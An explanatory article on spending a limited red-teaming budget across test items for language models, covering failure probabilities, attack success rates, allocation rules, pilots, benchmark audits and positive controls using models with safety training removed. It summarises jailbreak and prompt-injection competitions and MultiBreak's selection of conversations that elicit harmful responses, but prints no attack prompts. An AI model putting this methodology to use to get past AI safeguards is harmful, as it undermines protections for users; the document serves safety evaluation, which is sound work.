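# Spending a limited adversarial testing budget on language models where failures are plausible

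## How a testing budget is lost on items that give no information

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, is the search for inputs that make a language model fail. In a safety test, a model fails when it gives harmful help that it should have refused. In a test of ability, it fails when it answers wrongly. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as an email account or a command line, fails when it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or a message. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies run them too. The work has no natural end because attackers keep changing their methods. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this as the reason for studying competitions among human attackers.

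These competitions involve many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of all attempts. An attacker can learn from a near miss, so a low success rate is not in itself a waste. An attempt is wasted when the item could have produced only one result, because seeing that result tells the tester nothing new.

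### Items, attempts and the failure probability

The target model, or target, is the model under test. An item is one test case, such as a question or a harmful request, and the target may face the same item many times. An attempt is one try at making the target fail on an item, including judging the response. The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a response is a failure. The budget is whatever limits the number of attempts, usually money or computing time. Researchers tend to express it as a hard limit. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) cap the number of adversarial prompts in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to find as many different weaknesses as possible in a fixed number of interactions in *RedTopic*.

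Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same item can produce a safe response on one attempt and a failure on the next. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model an attempt as a pipeline in which an attacker turns the item into a prompt, the target responds, and a judge returns 1 for a failure or 0 for none. They treat each pass through the pipeline as a trial with a fixed chance of returning 1, the failure probability p. This probability depends on the attack, the target and the judge as well as the item.

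The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N: the share of items on which at least one of N attempts produces a failure. If attempts are independent, an item gets through N of them clean with probability (1 − p)^N, so

expected ASR@N = the average over all items of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

An item with p = 0.05 therefore fails within one attempt 5% of the time, within ten attempts 40% of the time and within fifty 92% of the time. Some published papers use "attack success rate" to mean successes divided by attempts, as Dziemian and colleagues do when they report 0.5% for the most robust model in the competition and 8.5% for the least. ASR@N also doesn't show how much effort each success took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success adds the same amount to the standard rate whether it took one query or the entire budget.

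CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a small experiment in which p varied widely between items. The target was an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the items came from five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every item had a p of 0.57, 25 independent attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some items must have had a p far below 0.57, possibly zero. An average p is therefore a poor guide to which item to try next.

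### Four kinds of item that waste attempts

Some items are so trivial for the target model that it cannot fail them. Near-trivial items are common in ability tests that have become too easy for current models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists repair or discard faulty questions in six physics benchmarks, then retested several models. On the 74 questions kept from one benchmark, PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's averages imply that it answered at least 67 correctly in all four attempts. Four correct answers do not prove that the failure probability p is zero, but a tester looking for failures would do better with other questions.

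Other items cannot produce a real failure, however willing the target is to comply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) identifies several in published sets of supposedly forbidden requests. One asks "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" but lists no symptoms. Another asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should never have seen in training. If the judge counts only specific and useful content as a failure, no attack can succeed on these items, because the target lacks the information it would need. A judge that counts any reply short of a refusal would record failures on them, but those would be judge errors.

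Items that cannot be passed also give no information, because the judge marks every response as a failure. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the causes into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 programming problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible. One problem's hidden tests import a function by a name that the problem statement never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

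Whether a task is impossible also depends on the model being tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the material in training. In its reasoning on one task, the model recalled release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required.

The last group is items on which the target really does fail on almost every attempt. The first failure can be valuable, but the next forty-nine are mostly repetition. In one physics problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right three numbers on all four attempts but added their reciprocals each time instead of the numbers themselves. In safety testing, such an item may provide no information about the attack. Souly and colleagues cite a supposedly forbidden question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answers without any attack.

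A model can fail every attempt at an item because it has a real weakness or because the item is broken, and broken items can be far more common. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the 250 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. They traced 143 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key and 95 to the grader. The model was at fault on the remaining 12. Across all six benchmarks, it was at fault on 19 of 308 questions. On these benchmarks, a tester who sent more attempts to the items with the highest failure rates would have spent most of them on benchmark errors.

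### Why "unanswerable" cuts both ways

Unanswerable items distort ability tests and safety tests in opposite directions. In an ability test that requires an answer, they produce false failures. One question in the physics audit asked for an energy without fixing a convention, and the two reasonable conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. A target that picks the convention the answer key doesn't use gets no credit, however good its physics. In a safety test made up of harmful requests, the target can always decline, so unanswerable items produce no failures. They lower the measured failure rate and make the target look safer than it is.

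A third sort of test includes unanswerable items on purpose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. It counts declining as correct and a confident answer as a failure. Models often fail this way, and extra training in reasoning made them worse at declining, by 24% on average. Removing all unanswerable items would fix the physics test but ruin this one, so testers need to know which responses the judge will count as failures before they call an item useless.

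### A ledger for 100 items

A worked example shows how much of a testing budget goes to items that never produce a failure. Suppose a tester has 100 items and allows up to 50 attempts on each, stopping at an item's first failure, which makes sense when one failure per item is enough. The probability p that an attempt produces a failure is 0 for 60 of the items, 0.05 for 30 and 0.5 for 10. Assume that attempts are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes.

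With no cap, the average wait for a first failure is 1/p attempts. With a cap of C attempts, the expected number is

(1 − (1 − p)^C) / p,

and it is simply C when p = 0. For p = 0.05 and a cap of 50, that gives about 18.5 attempts instead of 20, because about 8% of these items reach the cap without failing.

| Number of items | p | Expected attempts per item | Expected attempts in total | Items expected to fail |
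|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 18.5 | 554 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | | | 3,574 | 37.7 |

Items that cannot fail make up 60% of the list and take 84% of the attempts. The tester needs about 95 attempts to find each failing item, but would need about 15 without those items that cannot fail.

The stopping rule raises the share of attempts used on the sixty items that cannot fail from 60% to 84%. If the tester ran all 50 attempts on every item, the total would be 5,000, and those sixty items would take 60% of it. Stopping at the first failure saves about 1,426 attempts, all of them on items that can fail, while each item that cannot fail still uses all 50. The rule is still worth having, since it reduces the total number of attempts without missing any failing items.

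Raising the cap increases the share of attempts that go to the sixty items with p = 0, from about 70% at a cap of 10 to 98% at a cap of 500. Going from 50 to 500 would take about 27,046 more attempts, 27,000 of them on those sixty items, and would find the roughly two failing items that the smaller cap had missed. Real tests can show a similar pattern. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), where testing also stopped at the first success, about 89% of attempts in one condition went to requests for which none of the five attempts succeeded.

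Items that no model can pass use little of the testing budget, because each one "fails" on its first attempt and is not tried again, but they distort the findings. Adding ten of them to the hundred would use ten more attempts and produce about a fifth of the reported failures, all of them false.

### Fifty clean attempts

Dropping the sixty items would fix this, but the tester can't identify them from the attempts alone. An item with p = 0 will never fail in 50 attempts, and an item with p = 0.001 has a 95% chance of not failing either. Because a record with no failures is almost equally likely for both, it should barely change the tester's view of which kind of item produced it.

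Suppose each of the sixty items had a probability p = 0.001 of failing on each attempt. The tester would expect to use about 3,500 attempts instead of 3,574, and about three of the sixty would fail. Those three would prove that some items in the group are vulnerable, but the other 57 would still show no failures. ASR@50 would be about 41% instead of 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two cases are easy to tell apart at 1,000 attempts per item, where ASR@1000 is 40% if the sixty cannot fail and 78% if they have p = 0.001.

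Attackers who automate their work can make a thousand attempts, and ordinary use reaches far larger numbers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a model can respond safely throughout a small trial and still give dangerous help once it handles billions of requests. A failure probability of 0.001 means about a thousand failures in a million tries. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) considers well-behaved models whose unsafe responses may come once in a million samples, which a budget of ten samples per prompt has almost no chance of catching. It uses a term from medical statistics, censoring, for cases where testing stops before the event occurs. After 50 attempts without a failure, the tester knows only that the first failure, if there is one,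 would come later.

The hijacking competition left gaps of this kind too. For some pairs of model and scenario, Dziemian and colleagues had no successful attack to put into their benchmark, and participants had been free to spread their effort unevenly. The lack of a successful attack could mean that none is possible against that model or that too few people tried. Reading an item is sometimes enough to tell whether a failure is possible, as with the cancer question that lists no symptoms, but it isn't enough for a clear, answerable request that the target has refused fifty times.

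## What the budget is for, and the best split for each purpose

Whether to try a refused request a fifty-first time depends on what the tester wants to learn. One tester wants to find as many failing items as possible so that developers can fix them. Another wants the average failure rate over a set of items, perhaps to compare two versions of a model. A third wants ASR@k with k in the hundreds or thousands, to see what a persistent attacker could achieve. (Here k replaces the earlier N, and n is the number of attempts an item actually receives.) An item that should get most of the budget for one of these purposes can deserve almost none of it for another.

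Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) drew this distinction in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. They derived one rule for finding as many members of a class as possible, as in fraud detection, and another for estimating how common the class is, as in polling. The rules for adversarial testing are easiest to derive if the tester already knows every item's failure probability p, though in practice no tester does.

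### Finding as many failing items as possible

An attempt can add to the count of failing items only if its item has not already failed. It then adds one with probability p, so its value is p. If the tester is unsure of p, the attempt's value is the expected p, which is the average of the possible values of p weighted by how plausible each is after the attempts so far. The greedy rule is therefore to make each attempt on the item with the highest expected p among those that have not yet failed.

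This rule looks only one step ahead, but it is optimal as long as results on one item carry no information about another. A clean attempt can never raise an item's expected p, and a failure cuts the item's value to zero. An item's value therefore never rises, so choosing a lower-value attempt now never makes a higher-value one available later. By always taking the highest value, a tester with B attempts collects the B highest values available. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) restates this result for any set of options whose known expected rewards can only fall with use.

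The rule helps even a tester who can't tell the items apart. In the earlier list of 100 items, p is 0 for 60 of them, 0.05 for 30 and 0.5 for 10. If the tester knows this mix but not which item is which, every item starts with an expected p of 0.065. That falls to 0.042 after one attempt without a failure, 0.012 after ten and 0.002 after fifty. The greedy tester therefore tries every item once, then keeps cycling through those that haven't failed. With 500 attempts, this finds about 17 failing items. Working through the list one item at a time, with up to 50 attempts on each, finds about five. A tester who knew every p would find about 34.

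Sometimes the tester has to send all the attempts in one batch, without seeing results in between. The next planned attempt on an item then counts only if the m attempts already planned for it all come out clean, so its value is

p(1 − p)^m.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, uses this expression to divide samples among questions so that as many as possible get at least one correct answer. Adding attempts one by one wherever the expression is largest gives the exact optimum. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same gain, and *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) had already used a similar greedy rule to allocate computation. For a given m, the value peaks at p = 1/(m + 1), so a batch planner moves on from easy items quickly. After four planned attempts on an item with p = 0.5, a fifth is worth 0.031, less than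 the 0.05 for a first attempt on an item with p = 0.05.

The greedy rule loses its guarantee when items share a weakness. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items and two attempts, in which one attempt settles whether an item is a target. Two of the items are linked, so either both are targets or neither is. If the linked pair has a 30% chance of being targets and the separate item has a 35% chance, the greedy tester starts with the separate item and expects to find 0.65 targets. Starting with one of the pair raises this to 0.845, because if it is a target, the second attempt is certain to find another. They also prove that the greedy rule's shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Harmful requests on the same subject may well be linked in this way, which is a reason to try one from each group early.

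"As many failures as possible" can also mean counting every failure, including repeats on the same scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used a score of this kind to test an airline service agent on 70 scenarios. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. In replays of recorded trials with a budget of 50, their adaptive method reached 86% of the highest possible score, against 25% for an equal split. The weights are useful for any search, since a tester can multiply an item's expected p by the harm a failure would do. But if repeats count and all failures weigh the same, the best plan for the 100-item list is to spend the whole budget on a single item with p = 0.5, even though all the resulting failures would amount to one finding.

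### Estimating the average failure rate

To estimate an average over M items, the tester takes each item's share of failures in its n attempts and averages those shares. A single attempt gives 1 or 0, and its variance, the usual measure of random scatter, is p(1 − p). This is zero when the result is certain, at p = 0 or p = 1, and greatest at p = 0.5. Averaging n attempts divides it by n, so the estimated average has variance

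(1/M²) × the sum over items of p(1 − p)/n.

One more attempt on an item reduces its term in the sum by p(1 − p)/[n(n + 1)], or roughly p(1 − p)/n². If that saving is larger on one item than on another, moving an attempt across improves the estimate. At the best split the savings are equal everywhere, which makes n² proportional to p(1 − p):

n ∝ √(p(1 − p)).

This is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys that sample several groups. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that adding attempts one at a time, each where it reduces the variance of the estimate most, gives the exact best whole-number split.

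On the 100-item list, Neyman allocation cuts the variance to 34% of what an equal split gives. Most of the gain comes from skipping the sixty items that cannot fail, which alone would cut the variance to 40%. The possible gain is similar on real benchmarks. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 responses per question from six models on 18 groups of benchmark questions. With the success rates known, the best split gave about 40% of the variance of an equal split, averaged over 107 model-benchmark pairs.

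Neyman allocation assumes a fixed list of items. If the tester instead wants the average over a wider population of requests, and obtaining new requests uses none of the budget, repeating items is a mistake. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows, for a related quantity, that when the total number of responses is fixed, variance is lowest with one response per prompt and as many prompts as the budget allows. Repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from differences between prompts.

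A tester who reports a failure rate for each item needs a different split from one who reports only the overall average, and that split depends on which kind of error the tester wants to reduce. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) aims to keep the worst error on any single item small. This requires making p(1 − p)/n equal across items, so attempts go in proportion to p(1 − p) rather than its square root, and concentrate even more on items near p = 0.5. *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues, 2017) instead minimises the typical error per item, averaged over all items, which gives a flatter split in proportion to the cube root of p(1 − p).

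### Estimating ASR@k when k is large

Each item contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to ASR@k. The direct estimate puts the item's observed failure rate in place of p, and what matters is how far an error in that rate carries through. If the rate is off by a small amount d, then (1 − p)^k is off by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) × d. The variance of the rate is p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying it by the square of k(1 − p)^(k−1) gives the variance of the item's contribution:

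k² p(1 − p)^(2k−1) / n.

This has the same form as before, a fixed quantity divided by n, so the same balancing argument applies. The factor k² is the same for every item and drops out, leaving

n ∝ √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This is Lemma 1 of *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's pass@k is the same quantity as ASR@k, since "success" there can mean either a wanted or an unwanted result. At k = 1 the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Neyman allocation, as it should, because ASR@1 is the average failure rate.

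For larger k, the expression under the root is greatest at p = 1/(2k), where 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p). The items that most need attempts therefore have p = 0.5 when k = 1, and p = 0.0005 when k = 1,000. Items with p = 0.05 and p = 0.06 are both practically certain to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, so a tester doesn't need to tell them apart. When failures are rare, a small error in p changes the answer a lot, since the chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts is 39% at p = 0.0005 and 63% at p = 0.001.

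The argument uses a first-order approximation, which treats the curve as straight over the range of the error in p. This holds only if that error is small compared with 1/k. For an item at p = 1/(2k), the typical error after n attempts is about 1/√(2kn), which drops below 1/k only once n exceeds k/2. At k = 1,000, the approximation therefore needs well over 500 attempts on each of the hardest items, and a tester who can run several thousand could measure ASR@1000 almost directly. The lemma is more useful for identifying which items matter than for scheduling attempts. Kazdan and colleagues offer it as motivation for a forecasting method that works from far fewer attempts.

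### One budget, four items

An example with four items shows how much the purpose changes the split. The tester knows their failure probabilities, which are 0, 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.5. The table gives the share of attempts each item should receive for each purpose. For discovery, these are expected shares under the greedy rule.

| Purpose | p = 0 | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
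| Discovery with 20 attempts | 0% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Discovery with 1,000 attempts | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average failure rate (k = 1) | 0% | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| ASR@10 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.6% |
| ASR@100 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ASR@1000 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Zeros in the last two rows, outside the p = 0 column, are rounded.)

The item with p = 0 gets no attempts in any row. The item with p = 0.0005 gets 3% of the attempts when the purpose is to estimate the average rate and practically all of them when it is to estimate ASR@1000. If the tester dropped this item but still counted it as a zero, the average over the four items would change by only about 0.0001, but ASR@1000 would lose its only uncertain part. The easy item gets two-thirds of the attempts for the average rate, but is useless for discovery after its first failure.

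The discovery rows depend on the size of the budget in a way the others don't. The greedy tester starts with the item at p = 0.5, which takes two attempts on average, then moves to the one at p = 0.05, which takes about twenty. Whatever is left goes to the hard item, so the same rule can spend a small budget entirely on the easier items and a large one mostly on the hard item.

If the budget is large enough for the first-order formula to hold, a tester who follows Neyman allocation and then reports ASR@1000 gets about 33 times the variance of the best split, because the only item that matters for ASR@1000 received 3% of the attempts. Using the ASR@1000 split to estimate the average rate is worse, because it leaves almost no attempts for the two items that account for nearly all of that rate. An equal split gives about 2.2 times the lowest possible variance for the average rate and four times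 the lowest for ASR@1000, but it is reasonable for a tester who has to report both figures or hasn't yet decided between them.

Erraqabi and colleagues study deliberate compromises of this kind. In one of their examples, two options have equal variance and average rewards of 1 and 2. An even split gives the most accurate estimates, but always choosing the second option gives the largest total reward. They combine the two aims using a weight set by the designer, and the best split moves from one extreme to the other as that weight changes. A testing team could set such a weight between finding failures and measuring rates, but it would have to decide how many failures a given gain in precision is worth.

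### When attempts differ in cost

Some attempts cost more than others. One may be a single short question, while another requires an agent to work through a long task and a human judge to read the record. If an attempt on an item costs c, a tester whose purpose is discovery should rank items by expected p divided by c. An item with p = 0.5 then ranks below one with p = 0.05 if each attempt on it costs twenty times as much. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) gives a classical version of the rule for finding an object hidden in one of several boxes. When a single look settles whether the object is in a box, the searcher should open the boxes in descending order of probability divided by search time. With a fixed budget, the rule can be slightly suboptimal at the very end, when the money left doesn't cover the best remaining attempt.

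For estimation, cost enters through a square root. The tester now balances the saving in variance per unit of money, p(1 − p)/(cn²), and the best split becomes

n ∝ √(p(1 − p)/c),

as Morikawa and colleagues note for groups of equal size. The same step puts c under the root in the formula for ASR@k. An item whose attempts cost four times as much gets half as many of them, and so takes twice as much of the money. Cutting its attempts to a quarter, as a tester might do by instinct, would be an overcorrection.

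Real tests seldom meet the assumption that every response uses the same amount of the budget. When Shen and colleagues changed which questions received responses but kept the total number of responses fixed, the computation used to generate the responses they used rose by 2% to 6%, because some questions took more computation per response than others.

### The missing values of p

Every one of these rules requires p, which the testing is meant to measure. One can estimate p with a pilot, a small first round of attempts on every item, and put the observed rates into the formula. But Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that when the pilot is small, this can give less precise results than an even split, no matter how large the main experiment is.

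This happens because when all of an item's pilot attempts have the same result, its estimated variance is zero, and the formula assigns it no further attempts. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes this outcome for experiments that compare a treatment with a control. On an item with p = 0.05, five pilot attempts produce no failures 77% of the time, so a tester who followed the formula would stop testing about three-quarters of such items after the pilot and record their failure rate as zero.

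Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups of examples with error rates from 2% to 35%. Rules that treated the early variance estimates as exact had between 4 and 79 times the squared error of the ideal split, while an equal split had about 1.4 times. Accounting for the uncertainty about each variance brought the squared error to within about 15% of the ideal.

Shen and colleagues found the same weakness in a milder form, since the version they tested guaranteed every item at least one attempt after the pilot. Basing the split directly on the pilot results cut the variance by only 6% to 9% compared with an equal split, even with the pilot's length tuned in hindsight. Their own method pools the pilot results across items, so identical results on one item no longer give a variance estimate of zero. It cut the variance by 13% with a budget of eight attempts per item and by 34% with 64. Knowing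 every p would have cut it by about 60%, so having to estimate p loses much of the theoretical gain.

A pilot is least informative when the purpose is to estimate ASR@k for large k. Of the four items in the table, the one with p = 0.0005 shows no failures in five pilot attempts 99.75% of the time, so it usually looks the same as the one with p = 0. With k = 1,000, a tester who put those results into Lemma 1 would give neither item another attempt, although the first should get nearly the whole budget and the second none. Kazdan and colleagues accept that a tester must therefore spend some attempts even on items with p = 0.

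## Checking the items before testing starts

Reading an item can sometimes settle whether it can fail, which a pilot with no failures leaves open. The reading takes a little time once, whereas an item that cannot fail uses up attempts until the tester gives up on it. In the earlier list of 100 items, spotting just twenty of the sixty that cannot fail would save 1,000 attempts.

The checks that take the least effort should come first, because each check leaves fewer items for the next. A tester can start by removing duplicates and looking for vague wording, then confirm that a right answer or a real failure exists for each item. Running a positive control and making a few attempts without any attack take more effort.

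### Duplicates and vague requests

Published sets of harmful requests contain many repeated or similar items. Souly and colleagues (2024) noticed that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, asked for bomb-making instructions. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged nine such sets and used text-similarity software to drop requests whose meaning was too close to another's. This left only 125 of AdvBench's 520 requests and 14 of LatentJailbreak's 416. Some of the dropped requests duplicated items in other sets, so a tester using AdvBench alone would keep more than 125.

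Duplicates inflate the count of failing items, since one weakness can appear 24 times, and they give their topic extra weight in any average. But two near-identical requests can still have different values of p, and a similarity score doesn't show whether a change of wording affects the target's response. Grouping near-duplicates is safer than deleting them, because the tester can return to the rest of a group if there is budget left.

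Vague requests are harder to catch automatically. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 18,000 question-response pairs from six sets and found four common defects. Some requests gave models no reason to refuse, and some were wrapped in an artificial scenario. Others sounded malicious only because of a word like "illegally", so a harmless version of the question would get the same answer. The rest were ambiguous, such as a question about using malware to extract sensitive information that specified neither the malware nor the information. A judge has nothing definite to look for in a response to such a question. Huang and colleagues kept 200 items from a pool of 1,823 and rewrote most of the 200, but these figures don't show how many of the other items were defective.

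Souly and colleagues' standard for their 313 requests was that a person with internet access should be able to write a high-quality response within an hour. This makes responses easy to judge and limits the harm from publishing them. It also excludes requests that need expert knowledge, which may be the ones a developer worries about most. Testing those requires a different standard and better-qualified judges.

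### Whether the answer key is right

In a factual test, the next check is whether each question has an answer and whether the answer key gives it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Outside experts checked each question and its answer separately. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, to show where they disagreed with the key, and internal reviewers made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent expert teams then proposed repairs to the fixable ones, which made another 1,143 usable. Zhai and colleagues published the remaining 689 as uncertain, with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one.

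Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set than on the original. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. A tester looking for failures on the original set would have mistaken many errors in the items for weaknesses in the models.

Other audits report lower error rates, but they vary widely:

- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, contain errors.
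- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculation problems, or 26.6%, as likely errors.
- An audit of 690 factual items in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) kept 457. It accepted 83.6% of those from one source and only 42.6% of those from another.

Error rates vary partly with how strict the auditor is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. The method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed errors in 191 of them. The number fell to 118 when the researchers required agreement between models from two of three AI providers, and all three agreed on only 38. Reports of an error rate should therefore include who judged the items and by what standard.

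Reading every item takes a lot of work, so auditors often use models' answers to decide which items to read. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the answer key. Their method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments on both sides, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

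Six of the flagged items came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions that experts had validated, and Land and Bikel treat its answer keys as correct. Weaker models answered these six questions almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. A tester would want to keep such items because they may reveal a real weakness that many strong models share. Flagged items are therefore worth reading before any are deleted.

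*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 90 statistics questions. The researchers reviewed the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models could not see. The wrong keys need correcting and the missing material needs restoring, but the hard questions should stay as they are.

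Audits that start from disagreement also miss some defects. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its procedure does not detect defects in items that all the selected models answer correctly. For instance, if the models have memorised a wrong key, they will pass the item and nobody will review it. The audit software can have faults too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a case study of 200 items from five safety benchmarks, documents several that did not show in the reported numbers.

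### Positive controls

A positive control checks that failure is possible on an item by trying the item with a model or response known to fail. Laboratories do the same when they test a sample known to be positive. If that sample comes back negative, a negative result on an unknown sample means little.

To check a harmful request, the tester gives it to a model without refusal training and passes the response to the judge. If the judge counts the response as a failure, a failing response exists and the judge can recognise it. Models without refusal training are easy to obtain. One is Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B with its safety training removed. Souly and colleagues used it because they needed truly harmful responses to test their judges on, and few attacks worked on their other three models.

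This leaves open whether the response would help an attacker, which is hard to measure when nobody wants to publish the right answer to a dangerous question. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this problem by using harmless tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The researchers train or instruct a model to refuse the tasks, or reword the tasks to seem harmful. They then test a model without those restrictions to measure how well the first model could have done. For topics on which no one should write a sample response, a tester can similarly run the control on a harmless item of the same form.

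In an agent test, the tester can carry out the attacker's planted instruction by hand in the test environment and see whether the judge records it. If the instruction is to send an email, for example, the tester will find out in a few minutes whether the agent lacks a tool to send it or the judge looks in the wrong folder.

For each factual test item, the tester should check that a known wrong answer fails and that a correct one passes in any reasonable format. The tester also asks a strong reference model, or an expert with sources, to answer without seeing the key, to find out whether the item can be passed at all. An answer that matches the key is good evidence that the item is sound, although a model may have memorised the key. The tester reviews any item where the answer and the key differ.

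If a model without refusal training produces no response that the judge counts as a failure, the item may be impossible, but there are other possible explanations. The model may be too weak, and Souly and colleagues note that open models of this kind are less capable than the leading closed ones. The judge may be too strict, which the tester can check by giving it a response that experts agree should count. The result may also be bad luck, since a control model with a 10% chance of failing on each attempt will produce no failures in ten attempts 35% of the time. In a factual test, a question that neither the reference model nor the expert can answer may be broken or just very hard.

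A successful control also does not show that the target can fail. The target may lack the knowledge that the control model had, or it may refuse under every available attack. Souly and colleagues found that attacks can also make a model less capable, so an attacked target may give a vaguer response than an unrestricted model asked directly. A sensible policy is to repair or postpone an item that fails its control, and to give it no attempts only when something in the item itself justifies that, such as the missing symptoms.

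### A few attempts without an attack

In the last check, the tester runs each item on the target model perhaps three to five times without an attack, to find items that always pass or always fail. How to handle these items depends on the test.

| Type of item | Passes every time | Fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Keep it, since an attack may change the result | Record the failure, check that the request is really forbidden, and make no attacks on it |
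| Factual question | Give it low priority, but test a sample of such items | Check the key, the grader and any missing material |
| Question that should be declined | Keep it if the test includes attacks | Check that it really has no answer |

A safety test normally starts with harmful requests that the model refuses. Huang and colleagues require the model to refuse every item before they attack it. Mixtral-8x7B failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench, so they left it out of their study. For a developer testing that model, those failures would be the main finding and would take the least testing to find.

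Test sets that nearly all models pass are common in safety testing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public comparison of language models. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. Stewart and colleagues point out that the other three sets may still be informative about weaker models.

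A few attempts without a failure are weak evidence that a model won't fail on an item. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to three small open models. An AI judge that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues scored one response to each request. It found no failures for Llama 2-7B or Qwen3-8B, and failures on 24% of the requests for Vicuna-7B. The researchers then asked Llama 2 for 100 responses to each request, still without an attack, and the same judge found at least one failure on half of the requests.

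These results are compatible. If all 50 requests had the same p, failures on half of them within 100 attempts each would imply a p of about 0.007, and a single pass through the list would produce no failures 71% of the time. Some of the 100 responses were incoherent or off topic, so judge errors may account for part of the 50%. Even so, a tester who had dropped every request that Llama 2 refused once would have dropped all 50.

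Testers should fix the rules for these attempts in advance, because otherwise they can make an attack look better by choosing a lenient baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes taking the baseline's safety standard from a separately maintained safety benchmark instead of writing one for the attack study.

### How MultiBreak selects and expands its items

Song and colleagues combine several of these steps with a different selection method, based on whether attacks succeed. They wanted a large, varied set of conversations that lead models into harmful responses, and started with five existing sets of conversations and the nine sets of single requests. To remove conversations that only looked harmful, they tested the conversations on seven closed models. They kept conversations with a success rate of at least 35% from two of the sets, and conversations that had worked on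 at least two models from two others.

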